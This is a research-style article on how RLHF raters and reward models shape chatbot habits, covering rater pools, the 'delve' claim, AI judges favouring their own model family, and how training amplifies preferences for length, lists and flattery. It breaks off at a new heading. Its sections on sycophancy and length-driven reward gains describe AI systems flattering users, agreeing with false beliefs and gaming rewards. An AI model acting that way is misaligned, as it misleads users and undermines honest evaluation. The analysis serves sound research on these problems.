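In the PRISM dataset, facts about the raters mattered less than which of 21 language models had written each reply. The reward models had learned to favour the styles of popular models, and memorised the cases in which a rater preferred a less popular one. This shortcut raises accuracy on other comparisons from the same dataset but may fail elsewhere. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore recommend testing on user groups or language models absent from the training data.

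The reward models in the study probably memorised more than a normal one would, because Verhoeven and colleagues trained them for three passes through the data even though accuracy on unseen comparisons was best after one. On the other hand, the models were small, with 1 billion parameters. A partial repeat with 3 billion parameters gave similar results with slightly more memorisation, but reward models at large laboratories may behave differently.

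Their measure also mixes two effects. Leaving out a rater removes both the comparison being tested and everything else that person labelled, so the models may do worse because they weren't trained on that comparison or because they weren't trained on any of that rater's labels. A developer can separate these effects by testing only on new comparisons, some labelled by raters whose other labels were used in training and some by raters who were left out. Ideally both groups would label the same pairs of replies, so that neither gets the easier ones. Leaving out a whole vendor, country or recruitment wave at a time would also help, because raters chosen at random are likely to share the tastes of the colleagues who remain.

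### What developers disclose about their raters

Public datasets now tend to have far more raters than the early ones did. About 200 people in the United States rated 37,120 samples for *HelpSteer* (2023), the first dataset in Nvidia's HelpSteer series. HelpSteer3, released in 2025, has 40,476 comparisons from over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the paper on Community Alignment, reports 3,603 raters in five countries. The median rater completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249.

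Those two figures rule out extreme concentration. In the worst case, nearly half of the raters did almost nothing, about one in twenty completed 249 conversations, and the rest completed 26. The effective number of raters would still be over 600. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, avoids the problem by limiting each of its 599 raters to six samples.

| Dataset | Year | Raters | Effective number of raters |
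|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | about 40 | at most 40 |
| Anthropic's conversations | 2022 | about 20 supplied 80% | at most 31 |
| *HelpSteer* | 2023 | about 200 | at most 200 |
| HelpSteer3 | 2025 | over 6,400 | at most the number of raters |
| Community Alignment | 2025 | 3,603 | at least 600 |
| *PrivacyAlign* | 2026 | 599 | about 599 |

With a cap as strict as six labels per person, a team can learn almost nothing about each rater. An estimate of how often a rater prefers lists, for example, would have a standard error of about 20 percentage points. A cap of 300 labels per person would reduce that to about 3 points, and 50,000 labels would still come from at least 167 people.

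We can't infer from the number of annotators who worked on HelpSteer3 how many different tastes its labels reflect. Polish, for example, accounts for only about 180 comparisons, which a handful of people could have labelled. Wang and colleagues also collected three to five labels per comparison and kept the three that agreed most, which makes the labels more consistent but can hide disagreement. Suppose five raters give scores of 2, 2, 1, −2 and −2, where positive numbers favour the second reply. The average of all five is 0.2, which rounds to a tie. Dropping the two negative scores raises the average to 1.7, which rounds to a clear win for the second reply.

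Some datasets have only one rater. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 supplied the labels for UltraFeedback and Nectar, two public datasets from 2023. However many labels such a dataset has, the same model's preferences affect them all. Lambert writes that many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback or an existing reward model because collecting human data is so difficult. The preferences of one small pool of raters could therefore spread to models whose developers never hired a rater.

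The large laboratories disclose much less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they publish about their main models. Twelve of its 100 indicators cover how companies acquire training data, including data from human workers. IBM met all twelve, Google and Meta four each, Anthropic three, OpenAI one, and xAI and Mistral none.

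We can't work out even IBM's effective number of raters from its full marks, because the indicators cover data workers' instructions, pay, location and protections, but not how many workers there are or how unevenly they share the work. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) found that developers choose raters and combine their judgements in very different ways, and that their technical reports often explain these choices only partly or not at all. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and researchers, found that model providers had published no research on the risks of how they source labour.

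The small labelling teams of 2022 are not evidence that today's laboratories rely on equally few people. The laboratories' vendors may have thousands of raters, or a few dozen may produce most of the labels on a given subject. A developer could answer this without naming anyone by counting the labels under each rater's code and publishing the effective number of raters for every subject and language.

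## Do raters favour text that resembles their own?

A rater who compares two chatbot replies sees only text, and a model usually wrote both, so the rater cannot favour a compatriot as a skating judge can. If raters have a similar bias, it must be towards features of the text itself, such as vocabulary, grammar or opinions that resemble their own. Raters from one country would share this bias, so hiring more of them would not average it out.

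### Why chatbots say "delve"

The best-known suspected case of raters favouring text that resembles their own is the word "delve". *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) reports that "delves" rose from 0.2 occurrences per million words of biomedical abstracts in 2020 to 14.4 in 2024. In abstracts that GPT-3.5 wrote for the study, it occurred 183 times per million.

In the Guardian in 2024, the journalist Alex Hern wrote that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States, and proposed that African workers had passed it on to the models they helped train. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, traces the spread of the idea. Rohit Aggarwal, a professor at the University of Utah, repeated it on LinkedIn and wondered whether Nigerian raters had also made ChatGPT's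 emails so polite. When the investor Paul Graham called "delve" a sign of ChatGPT, Nigerians replied that they had long used such words in formal writing.

The known facts about the labelling give the idea little support. TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* describes people in Kenya who labelled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse to train a detector for toxic text, which is a different job from choosing the better of two replies. Eco-Business' *AI boom is dream and nightmare for workers in Global South* mentions a rater in Nigeria but does not connect that person's work with ChatGPT. In a survey for the InstructGPT paper, the most common nationalities among the 19 raters who answered were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American.

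No one has confirmed that "delve" is especially common in Nigerian English, either. Juzek and Ward looked for their 21 overused words in the International Corpus of English and did not find them especially common in any national variety. But most of its national collections have only about a million words, and "delve" occurs once or twice per million words in news and on Wikipedia, so each collection should contain only one or two examples, too few to compare countries. Ugwuanyi checked a much larger collection of news and found that "delve into" is most frequent in places such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, not in Nigeria or Ghana. This is better evidence, but Hern compared Nigeria with England and the United States, and Nigeria could rank below Malaysia and still be above both.

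### Three claims in one story

The story combines three claims: training on preferences makes a model use certain words more often, raters prefer texts containing those words, and they do so because the words belong to their own dialect.

There is good evidence that a reward can make a word more frequent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to mention goblins, and how use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select; raters' dialects played no part. This reward gave higher scores to replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all replies but two thirds of the mentions of goblins, making them nearly 80 times as common in its replies as in others. The word also spread to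 replies without that personality.

For words like "delve", the evidence is less direct. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) used two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 to continue 9,853 abstracts from 2020. The Base version was trained only to continue text, while the Instruct version also went through preference training. "Nuanced" occurred 0.6 times per million words in Base's text and 51 times in Instruct's, and "underscore" rose from 4 to 125. Of 32 words that earlier research listed as typical of chatbots, 28 were more common in Instruct's text.

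However, Instruct had also learned from example replies, and a model can pick up words from the replies it imitates. Hern describes workers supplying examples of input and output. If that is how "delve" got into ChatGPT, raters' preferences may have played no part.

To test whether raters prefer such words, Juzek and Ward had Llama Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They scored each version by how many of the words that Instruct uses unusually often it contained, and paired high-scoring with low-scoring versions of similar length. To choose between the versions in each pair, they recruited 400 people in countries of the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa. After excluding inattentive participants, they had 4,039 choices, 52.4% of which were for the version with more of these words.

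This is weak support. Juzek and Ward say that a regression allowing for differences between participants and items confirms the preference, but the test they report compares the share with zero instead of 50%. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the true share could easily be 50%. The experiment also didn't test "delve", because Juzek and Ward had removed every version containing it or another notorious AI word.

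Their earlier experiment did include "delve" and had the opposite result. Participants in India chose against abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence about 58% of the time. There was no clear preference for or against abstracts with other overused words. Participants may already have learned to associate "delve" with ChatGPT, so a 2024 experiment cannot show what raters liked before ChatGPT was released.

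Neither experiment tests the claim about dialect, because neither compared raters who speak different varieties of English. Juzek and Ward don't settle whether dialect, age, location or the task itself explains the preference. Hurried raters anywhere might take an elaborate word as a sign of quality. Dialect would also have to explain how quickly the favourite words change. In Juzek and Ward's tests, "delves" fell from 183 occurrences per million words with GPT-3.5 to 23 with GPT-4o-mini, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. OpenAI may have changed its raters or discouraged "delve" deliberately.

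A cheap, direct test would be to have raters in Nigeria and the United States compare the same pairs of replies, with the two replies in each pair differing only in whether they use "delve" or "look". If Nigerians chose "delve" five percentage points more often than Americans, about 1,600 independent labels from each country would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### How much a rater's background explains

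Most research on how raters' backgrounds affect their ratings has used offensive or harmful text. In 2019 Sap and colleagues showed that toxicity labels are often biased against African American English. Tweets by its speakers were more likely to be labelled offensive. Later work by Sap and colleagues, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite, linked toxicity labels to raters' beliefs and identities.

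In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for similar differences by asking 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI replies to prompts about gender. Men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages are probably changes in odds, which is what the type of regression used normally measures. If so, where a woman has a 50% chance of giving a toxicity rating above some level, a man has a 45% chance. Where a White participant has a 50% chance of giving an emotional awareness rating above some level, a Black participant has a 59% chance.

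People within a group still disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity, where 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group. Knowing that a rater is a liberal woman therefore does little to help predict how she will rate a particular reply.

Other datasets also suggest that background explains a small share of the differences in labels:

| Source | What people labelled | Result |
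|---|---|---|
| *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) | Social media posts about US elections | Ideology accounts for about 3% of the variance in hate-speech labels |
| *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) | Sexism in tweets | Demographics and unexplained error together account for 8% of the variance |
| *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) | Five datasets | Demographics predict ratings of politeness and toxicity well, but safety ratings poorly |

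The 3% is the square of the reported Cramér's V of 0.17, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. The safety ratings are especially informative because about 123 people rated each item, and demographics explained little of their wide disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, likewise concludes that the effects of identity depend on the task and that adding demographic facts to a model may improve its predictions only slightly.

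Raters' backgrounds can do harm even when they explain little of the variance in labels. In the study of sexist tweets, annotators from Africa had 0.06 times the comparison group's odds of applying the label. If the comparison group had a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist, annotators from Africa would have a chance of about 6%. This difference adds little to the total variance if few raters belong to the group, but it would change most of the borderline labels if the group supplied nearly all of them. The share of variance therefore depends on who is in the pool, and a pool from one country can appear free of national differences because it has no raters from elsewhere for comparison.

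There is less evidence on choices between two AI replies. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), native speakers of South Asian languages were 50% less likely than native English speakers to prefer replies that the researchers had rewritten to be less harmful. Only 57 people took part, too few to separate the effect of language from individual taste.

### From raters to models

Ali and colleagues also trained seven models on ratings from different groups. Models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings differed by 5.0 percentage points on the researchers' measures of behaviour. The difference was 4.7 points between White and Black raters and 3.4 points between women and men. Raters' backgrounds can therefore affect a model's behaviour, at least when all its raters come from one group.

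According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that commercial models trained on human feedback moved towards the opinions of liberal, richer and better-educated people, and reflected those of older and religious adults less well. A pool of young, educated raters could produce this pattern, but so could the instructions that companies write for them. Comparing a model before and after training cannot separate the two.

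Dialect is a closer parallel to "delve". Ryan and colleagues showed in 2024 that preference training affects several global dialects of English unequally. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models. They used software to turn prompts and replies into African American English and checked whether the models still scored the better reply higher. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

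All 17 models also gave higher scores to the original replies than to the versions converted into African American English, often by a wide margin. But the conversion may have produced awkward text. With pairs that people had written, six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American English version higher and two showed no clear difference. However, Mire and colleagues had to score these texts without a prompt, which reward models are not trained to do. Together, the two results do not establish a general bias against the dialect.

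*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) kept the answer the same and changed only the dialect of the question. Eight of ten reward models gave significantly different scores, but the differences were small and changed direction with the subject. They may also have no effect on training, which depends only on differences between replies to the same prompt. A reward model can score all replies to questions in one dialect lower and still rank them correctly. The drop in accuracy that Mire and colleagues found is more worrying because it means the ranking changed.

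None of these dialect studies links a reward model's scores to the dialect of the people who labelled its data. The underlying language model could have acquired the same tendencies from its pretraining text, before any rater was involved.

### AI raters and the models they taught

AI raters allow a cleaner test, because researchers know which model produced each text and can have every rater score every text. Earlier studies found that language models can recognise their own writing and prefer it. Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) asked whether a model also favours text from other models that learned from its writing.

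They gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, and trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each one's replies. The three large models then acted as raters and compared the students' answers in pairs. For students A and B, taught by raters a and b, the leakage score is

½ · [(W(A, a) − M_A) / M_A + (W(B, b) − M_B) / M_B]

W(A, a) is the share of comparisons that rater a awards to student A, and M_A is the average of W(A, a) and W(A, b). Suppose each rater gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%. Both averages are 50%, so the score is 20%. If the raters agreed, the score would be zero no matter how much better one student was.

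| Pair of raters | Students based on Mistral 7B | Students based on Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score does not identify which of two raters is biased. In the example, each could favour its own student by 10 points, or one could favour its student by 20 while the other is fair. The two large results both involve Gemini. Gemini alone may favour its student, or GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences that differ from Gemini's. The table therefore shows that the choice of rater can matter a great deal, but not that every model favours its own students.

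The raters did not need to know whose student they were judging to favour their own. When Li and colleagues asked them to identify their own students' answers, they were right between 30% and 53% of the time, no better than guessing. The answers did carry a recognisable style, since a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time. In a later test, having another model rewrite the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

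A closely related model could also replace the teacher as the rater. The score was 8.9% for another model from the same series as the teacher and 2.8% for one from an older series in the same family.

The students in the table learned by imitating the large models' text, but in a reward-model project the AI rater usually supplies only labels. Li and colleagues tested a similar setup using direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. When the large models only chose between existing replies, the leakage score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. Students seem to pick up a model's preferences much more strongly by imitating its text than by learning from its choices.

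### Favouring one's own family

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used a design much like comparing a skating judge's scores for a compatriot with those from the rest of the panel. Models from four open-model families compared replies from all four, but no model rated its own text.

Counting how often each rater chose its own family's replies is misleading because the families differed in quality. By that measure, Qwen's rater favoured its own family by 16 percentage points and Yi's did not favour its own at all, but Qwen's replies were the best and Yi's the worst. Awuni and colleagues removed the effect of quality by comparing how different raters treated the same family's replies. Every rater then showed a preference for its own family, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with Qwen and Yi both at 7.6. Swapping the order of the replies changed the winner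 in 55% of pairs. Awuni and colleagues counted those pairs as ties, which hides any preference in them, so the figures may be too low.

The study also offers the most direct evidence that raters favour text resembling their own. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of a text, and by this measure replies from a rater's own family were about twice as predictable per piece as other replies. Allowing for predictability reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. This is a correlation, and some other feature of the text could explain both the predictability and the preference, but it fits the finding that removing a student's style reduces leakage. Nobody has made a comparable measurement for human raters.

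### Replacing one AI rater with a panel

A developer who takes every label from one model has effectively one rater. Using a panel of different models raises the effective number, but their overlapping mistakes keep it below the size of the panel, just as correlated tastes do among people. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones.

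*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a somewhat better figure, 3.5 for ten models, and finds that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed does not remove the shared errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that repeated votes from one model are worth even less. Errors in repeated Qwen3 votes had a correlation of at least 0.94, and using five votes instead of one raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46% to 48%.

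Partiality towards one family is a different problem from shared mistakes, and a mixed panel can still offset it. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the composition of a panel that represented all four families equally altered 18.5% of results. Developers can also avoid raters from the policy's own family, although they may not know which models' text the policy has learned from.

Another option is to measure the preference and correct for it. Li and colleagues tested this on comparisons that people had already labelled, each including a reply from a model taught by GPT-4. They calculated how often GPT-4 chose its student's reply when people preferred the other one, minus how often it made the opposite mistake. The difference was 17.8 percentage points. Changing the instructions did not help, and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it only to 15.6. Estimating the bias on a separate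 set of comparisons and adjusting the scores reduced it to 7.3. Without the human labels, they could not have told whether GPT-4 favoured its student or the student's replies were better.

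## Length, lists and flattery: habits that raters share, and how training enlarges them

Li and colleagues could correct GPT-4's bias because they had people's choices as a standard. But people can share a bias too. If most people like lists a little too much, no single rater looks unusual, and hiring more raters doesn't change the result.

### What a larger pool removes

In the weighted average of tastes that a reward model learns, each rater's taste is the population's average taste μ plus that rater's own deviation d_j. Since the raters' shares of the labels, s_j, add up to 1,

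learned taste = μ + Σ s_j · d_j

Suppose the average person favours a list over equally good prose by μ = 0.2 reward points, and individual tastes have a standard deviation of one point. As the effective number of raters grows, their deviations from the average cancel out more fully, but μ stays at 0.2.

| Effective number of raters | Common part | Typical size of the random part | Typical share of labels for the list |
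|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 44–66% |
| 31 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 51–59% |
| 500 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 54–56% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 55% |

A reward model trained on 10,000 raters learns their common taste, μ, almost exactly, but with five raters chance can hide μ or triple it. Comparing raters with one another can't reveal μ, because it cancels out of the difference between any two of them. The same is true of the shared shift that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect among raters under strain.

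Large crowds do seem to have common tastes. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) examined 49,865 pairs of replies that Arena visitors had voted on. The winning replies averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160, and the winners also had more bold text, lists and exclamation marks. But longer replies may win because they contain more useful information. To find out whether people like the length itself, a researcher has to change the length and keep everything else the same.

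### Pairs of replies that differ in one feature

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tried to do this for five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness (many broad claims with little detail). For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to add the feature, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. In their example for jargon, a plain sentence about healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

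Four open reward models scored both versions. Three people also compared each pair, and their majority choice served as the human standard. For four features, the judges were paid participants in the United States and Britain, about 300 per feature, who judged at most three pairs each. For vagueness, three members of the research team, who knew what the study was about, judged every pair.

The paper first measures skew, the share of pairs in which a reward model prefers the version with more of the feature. Averaged over the four models, skew was 89.5% for structure, 60.1% for length, about 61% for vagueness and 47.5% for jargon. People preferred the structured version about as often as the models did, but they chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time and the one with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. They chose the flattering version about half the time, slightly more often than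 the reward models did. Three commercial chatbots acting as raters chose the flattering version in roughly 75–85% of pairs.

The second measure, miscalibration, is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority disagree. It averaged 39.4%, ranging from 12.6% for structure to over 50% for jargon and vagueness. These figures depend partly on how one-sided the choices are. If a model and a group of people each independently picked the structured version 89.5% of the time, they would disagree on only 19% of pairs. For jargon, the same calculation gives 49%. So the reward models were no better than chance at predicting which jargon-filled replies people would prefer, and only somewhat better than chance for structure.

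### What the training data proves about raters

All four reward models were trained on the same public collection of preference pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues checked 2,500 of these pairs for the five features. When only one reply was structured, it was the preferred reply 65.5% of the time. When only one reply used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time.

They describe these labels as human choices, but most are not. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists who labelled the 81,973 pairs in the collection's first version. Another reward model, ArmoRM, labelled 73% and GPT-4 labelled 10%. Only 17% rest on human labels, and nearly half of those concern safety. For the safety pairs, a fixed rule chose the refusal when the request was harmful and the other reply when it was harmless. In the remaining 7,221 pairs, 9% of the total, people had rated how helpful the replies were.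 The second version, which the four reward models used, dropped about 5,000 of ArmoRM's pairs, so the human share is only slightly higher.

The tracing therefore shows a preference for lists in the labels, but it doesn't show that human raters shared it. ArmoRM itself may be the source, though a bias towards list markers themselves seems an unlikely explanation. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 200 pairs per format, where the two replies differed only in that one had its formatting removed. ArmoRM scored the version with bold text higher in 98% of pairs, but the version with a list higher in only 50.5%. Half of ArmoRM's pairs are mathematics problems, where a solution in numbered steps may also be more complete.

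Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that reward models turn slight patterns in the data into stronger preferences. The rise from 65.5% in the labels to 89.5% in the edited pairs doesn't establish this, because the two figures measure different things. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 65.5% share corresponds to a lead of 0.64 points. A reward model that had learned exactly this lead would score the structured version higher in every otherwise equal pair, so its skew would be 100%. The correlations are better evidence that the models' preferences differ from people's. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

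To show that labels cause a habit, researchers have to change the labels and retrain the model. Zhang and colleagues first removed all pairs containing bold text or lists from a dataset. A reward model trained on the remaining data preferred lists in 51% of edited pairs. When they added pairs in which a list always won, making up 0.7% of the data, the preference for lists rose to 77.5%. The same amount of data favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

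One rater in a pool of 143 equally active people also supplies 0.7% of the labels. But to have the same effect, that rater would need to see only pairs that differ in formatting and choose the list every time. Ordinary pairs usually differ in other ways too, and a rater who prefers lists won't always choose them, so that person would have a smaller effect.

A reward model can also have a bias before it is trained on a particular group of raters' preferences. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) uses a regression to estimate how many points each feature of a reply adds to a reward model's score. Eloquence added 1.40 points in a model trained on other datasets, but only 0.81 in a version also trained on Anthropic's human preference data. Training on those raters' preferences apparently weakened a bias that a developer might have blamed on them.

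### Repair with edited pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the habits with more training. They took pairs from the collection in which neither reply had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing reply, and left the other reply as the winner. They trained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature. For structure and jargon, they also included 250 ordinary examples from Arena.

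| Feature | Change in skew, in points (95% interval) | Change in miscalibration, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

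Average miscalibration fell by 6.9 points, to 32.5%. The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. But miscalibration clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness, and the vagueness result depends on the research team's own judgements.

Miscalibration may have worsened for structure and sycophancy. The reward models already rewarded these features no more than people did, and training on the new edited pairs made them reward the features less. An edited pair marks the reply with the feature as worse but doesn't show how much people like the feature. A team should therefore first measure people's preference on edited pairs, then stop adding examples when the reward model matches it.

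Zhang and colleagues instead aimed for a reward model indifferent to formatting. They split the score into one part for quality and one for formatting, and penalised any correlation between the quality part and the amount of bold text or the number of list items. The preference for bold fell from 89% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with no overall loss of accuracy on RewardBench. Deleting every pair with formatted replies reduced the bias about as much, but it removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. However, a model indifferent to lists is badly miscalibrated by the standard of *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, because people usually preferred the structured version.

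### How policy training enlarges a preference

The policy that maximises the usual objective, average reward minus β · KL, is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model writes reply y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective for any policy π. The result is

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

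The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so no other policy does better.

Suppose replies with a list score 0.2 points higher than equally good replies without one. Training multiplies the odds of a list by e^(0.2/β). With β at 0.1, the factor is e² ≈ 7.4, so a model that starts out using lists in half of its replies ends up using them in 88%.

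| Penalty β | Odds multiplied by | Lists, starting from 50% | Lists, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% | 86% |

A lead of 0.2 points means raters choose the list 55% of the time. After training with β at 1, a policy that started from an even split also produces the list 55% of the time. A smaller penalty makes it produce the list more often than raters chose it.

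The formula applies equally to a taste that everyone shares and one that only a few busy raters have. With the equivalent of 31 raters, the random part is typically 0.18 points. If the population is indifferent to lists but the random part favours them, that alone would raise the policy's use of lists from 50% to 86% at a β of 0.1.

Training usually stops well short of this optimum. Zhang and colleagues started one of their runs with a β of 0.01, at which a lead of 0.2 points would multiply the odds by nearly 500 million. The table therefore shows which way training pushes and how much the penalty matters, but it can't be used to predict the result of a particular run.

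### When agreement with the user grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same formula to ask when training makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Suppose the starting model agrees with the user in a share p of its replies and corrects the user in the rest. Then

change in the share that agrees = p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing replies and m₀ is the average over the correcting ones. Sycophancy grows exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the penalty is strong, the change is approximately

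p · (1 − p) · (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting) / β

so it is enough to compare the two average rewards. The factor p · (1 − p) is close to zero if the starting model almost always corrects the user, so a model that is sure of its facts has little sycophancy for weak training to enlarge.

When the penalty is weaker, rare replies with very high rewards can reverse the result. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% score 5, so agreeing replies average 1 and corrections average 0.05. If agreeing replies start at a 50% share, training raises it to 60% with β at 2 and to 52% with β at 1, but lowers it to 3% with β at 0.5. Similarly, a few flattering replies with very high rewards can make flattery more common even when corrections have the higher average. A developer who checks only the average rewards could miss either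 case.

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in average reward to the raters. For each pair of replies, one agreeing and one correcting, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one, then average these log-odds. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, this average equals the gap in reward. If it doesn't, agreeing replies are guaranteed a higher average reward only when the average log-odds exceed a margin for the model's error.

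A reward model can score correction above agreement on average even when raters choose agreement more often. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where the false belief is dangerous. They choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds of choosing it are about −0.09, so the reward model scores correction slightly higher.

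Raters might favour replies that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared belief has a stronger effect when raters write their own prompts, as Anthropic's early workers did, because they then judge replies to their own beliefs. They did not test this, but a team could do so by having the prompt's author and a stranger judge the same pairs of replies.

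They did test how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took questions to which a user had added a suggestion or a challenge, such as a mistaken guess at the answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Three open reward models trained on human preferences gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and scored the correcting replies higher on the rest.

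Even the 30–40% may not all reflect a preference for agreement. The instructions for writing agreeing replies may also have made their tone more encouraging, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length. One of their sample prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so a reply that agrees does not endorse a false belief.

They then had a language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The gap in average reward therefore predicted the direction of the change, as expected when replies are selected by reward. A model was also more sycophantic after full policy training than before it.

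For a remedy, they derive the smallest change to the reward that prevents any increase. It subtracts a fixed penalty from replies that agree with a false belief:

penalty = β · log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative

If agreement raises the reward by exactly 0.2 points in every case, the penalty is 0.2. The policy then agrees as often as the starting model did, which may still be too often. The method needs a reliable way to detect both agreement and false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues did not try it in training.

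### Habits that grew in trained policies

Zhang and colleagues measured formatting before and after preference training. Llama-3-8B-SFT, which had only learned to imitate examples, used bold text in 0.4% of its replies and lists in 27%. A public model produced by several rounds of preference training used bold in 41.5% and lists in 49%. A model from another project used bold in only 8% but lists in 57%.

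The odds of bold text rose by a factor of about 190. With β at 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.53 points for bold text would be enough to cause this, which corresponds to raters preferring bold in 63% of otherwise equal pairs. The cause may be more complicated, because training also improved the replies in other ways.

In a more controlled experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained copies of one policy on each of the reward models they had deliberately biased. The copies' replies contained more of whatever formatting the reward model had learned to favour. Even the reward model whose preference data contained no formatted replies made formatting more common. Methods that generate and score new replies during training enlarged the habits more than a single round of training on a fixed set of replies.

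In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 comparisons of answers to open questions. The human raters favoured longer answers only slightly, but the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) during training. When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, they found that the reward had hardly risen. Greater length accounted for 98% of the total gain in reward.

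That figure is uncertain because few answers from the two models were similar in length. In a run with three times the KL penalty, the answers grew only to 120 tokens, and length accounted for 85% of a much smaller gain. The stronger penalty limited the growth, as the formula predicts, but it did not lead to many better ways of earning reward.

### When a shared habit is a real preference

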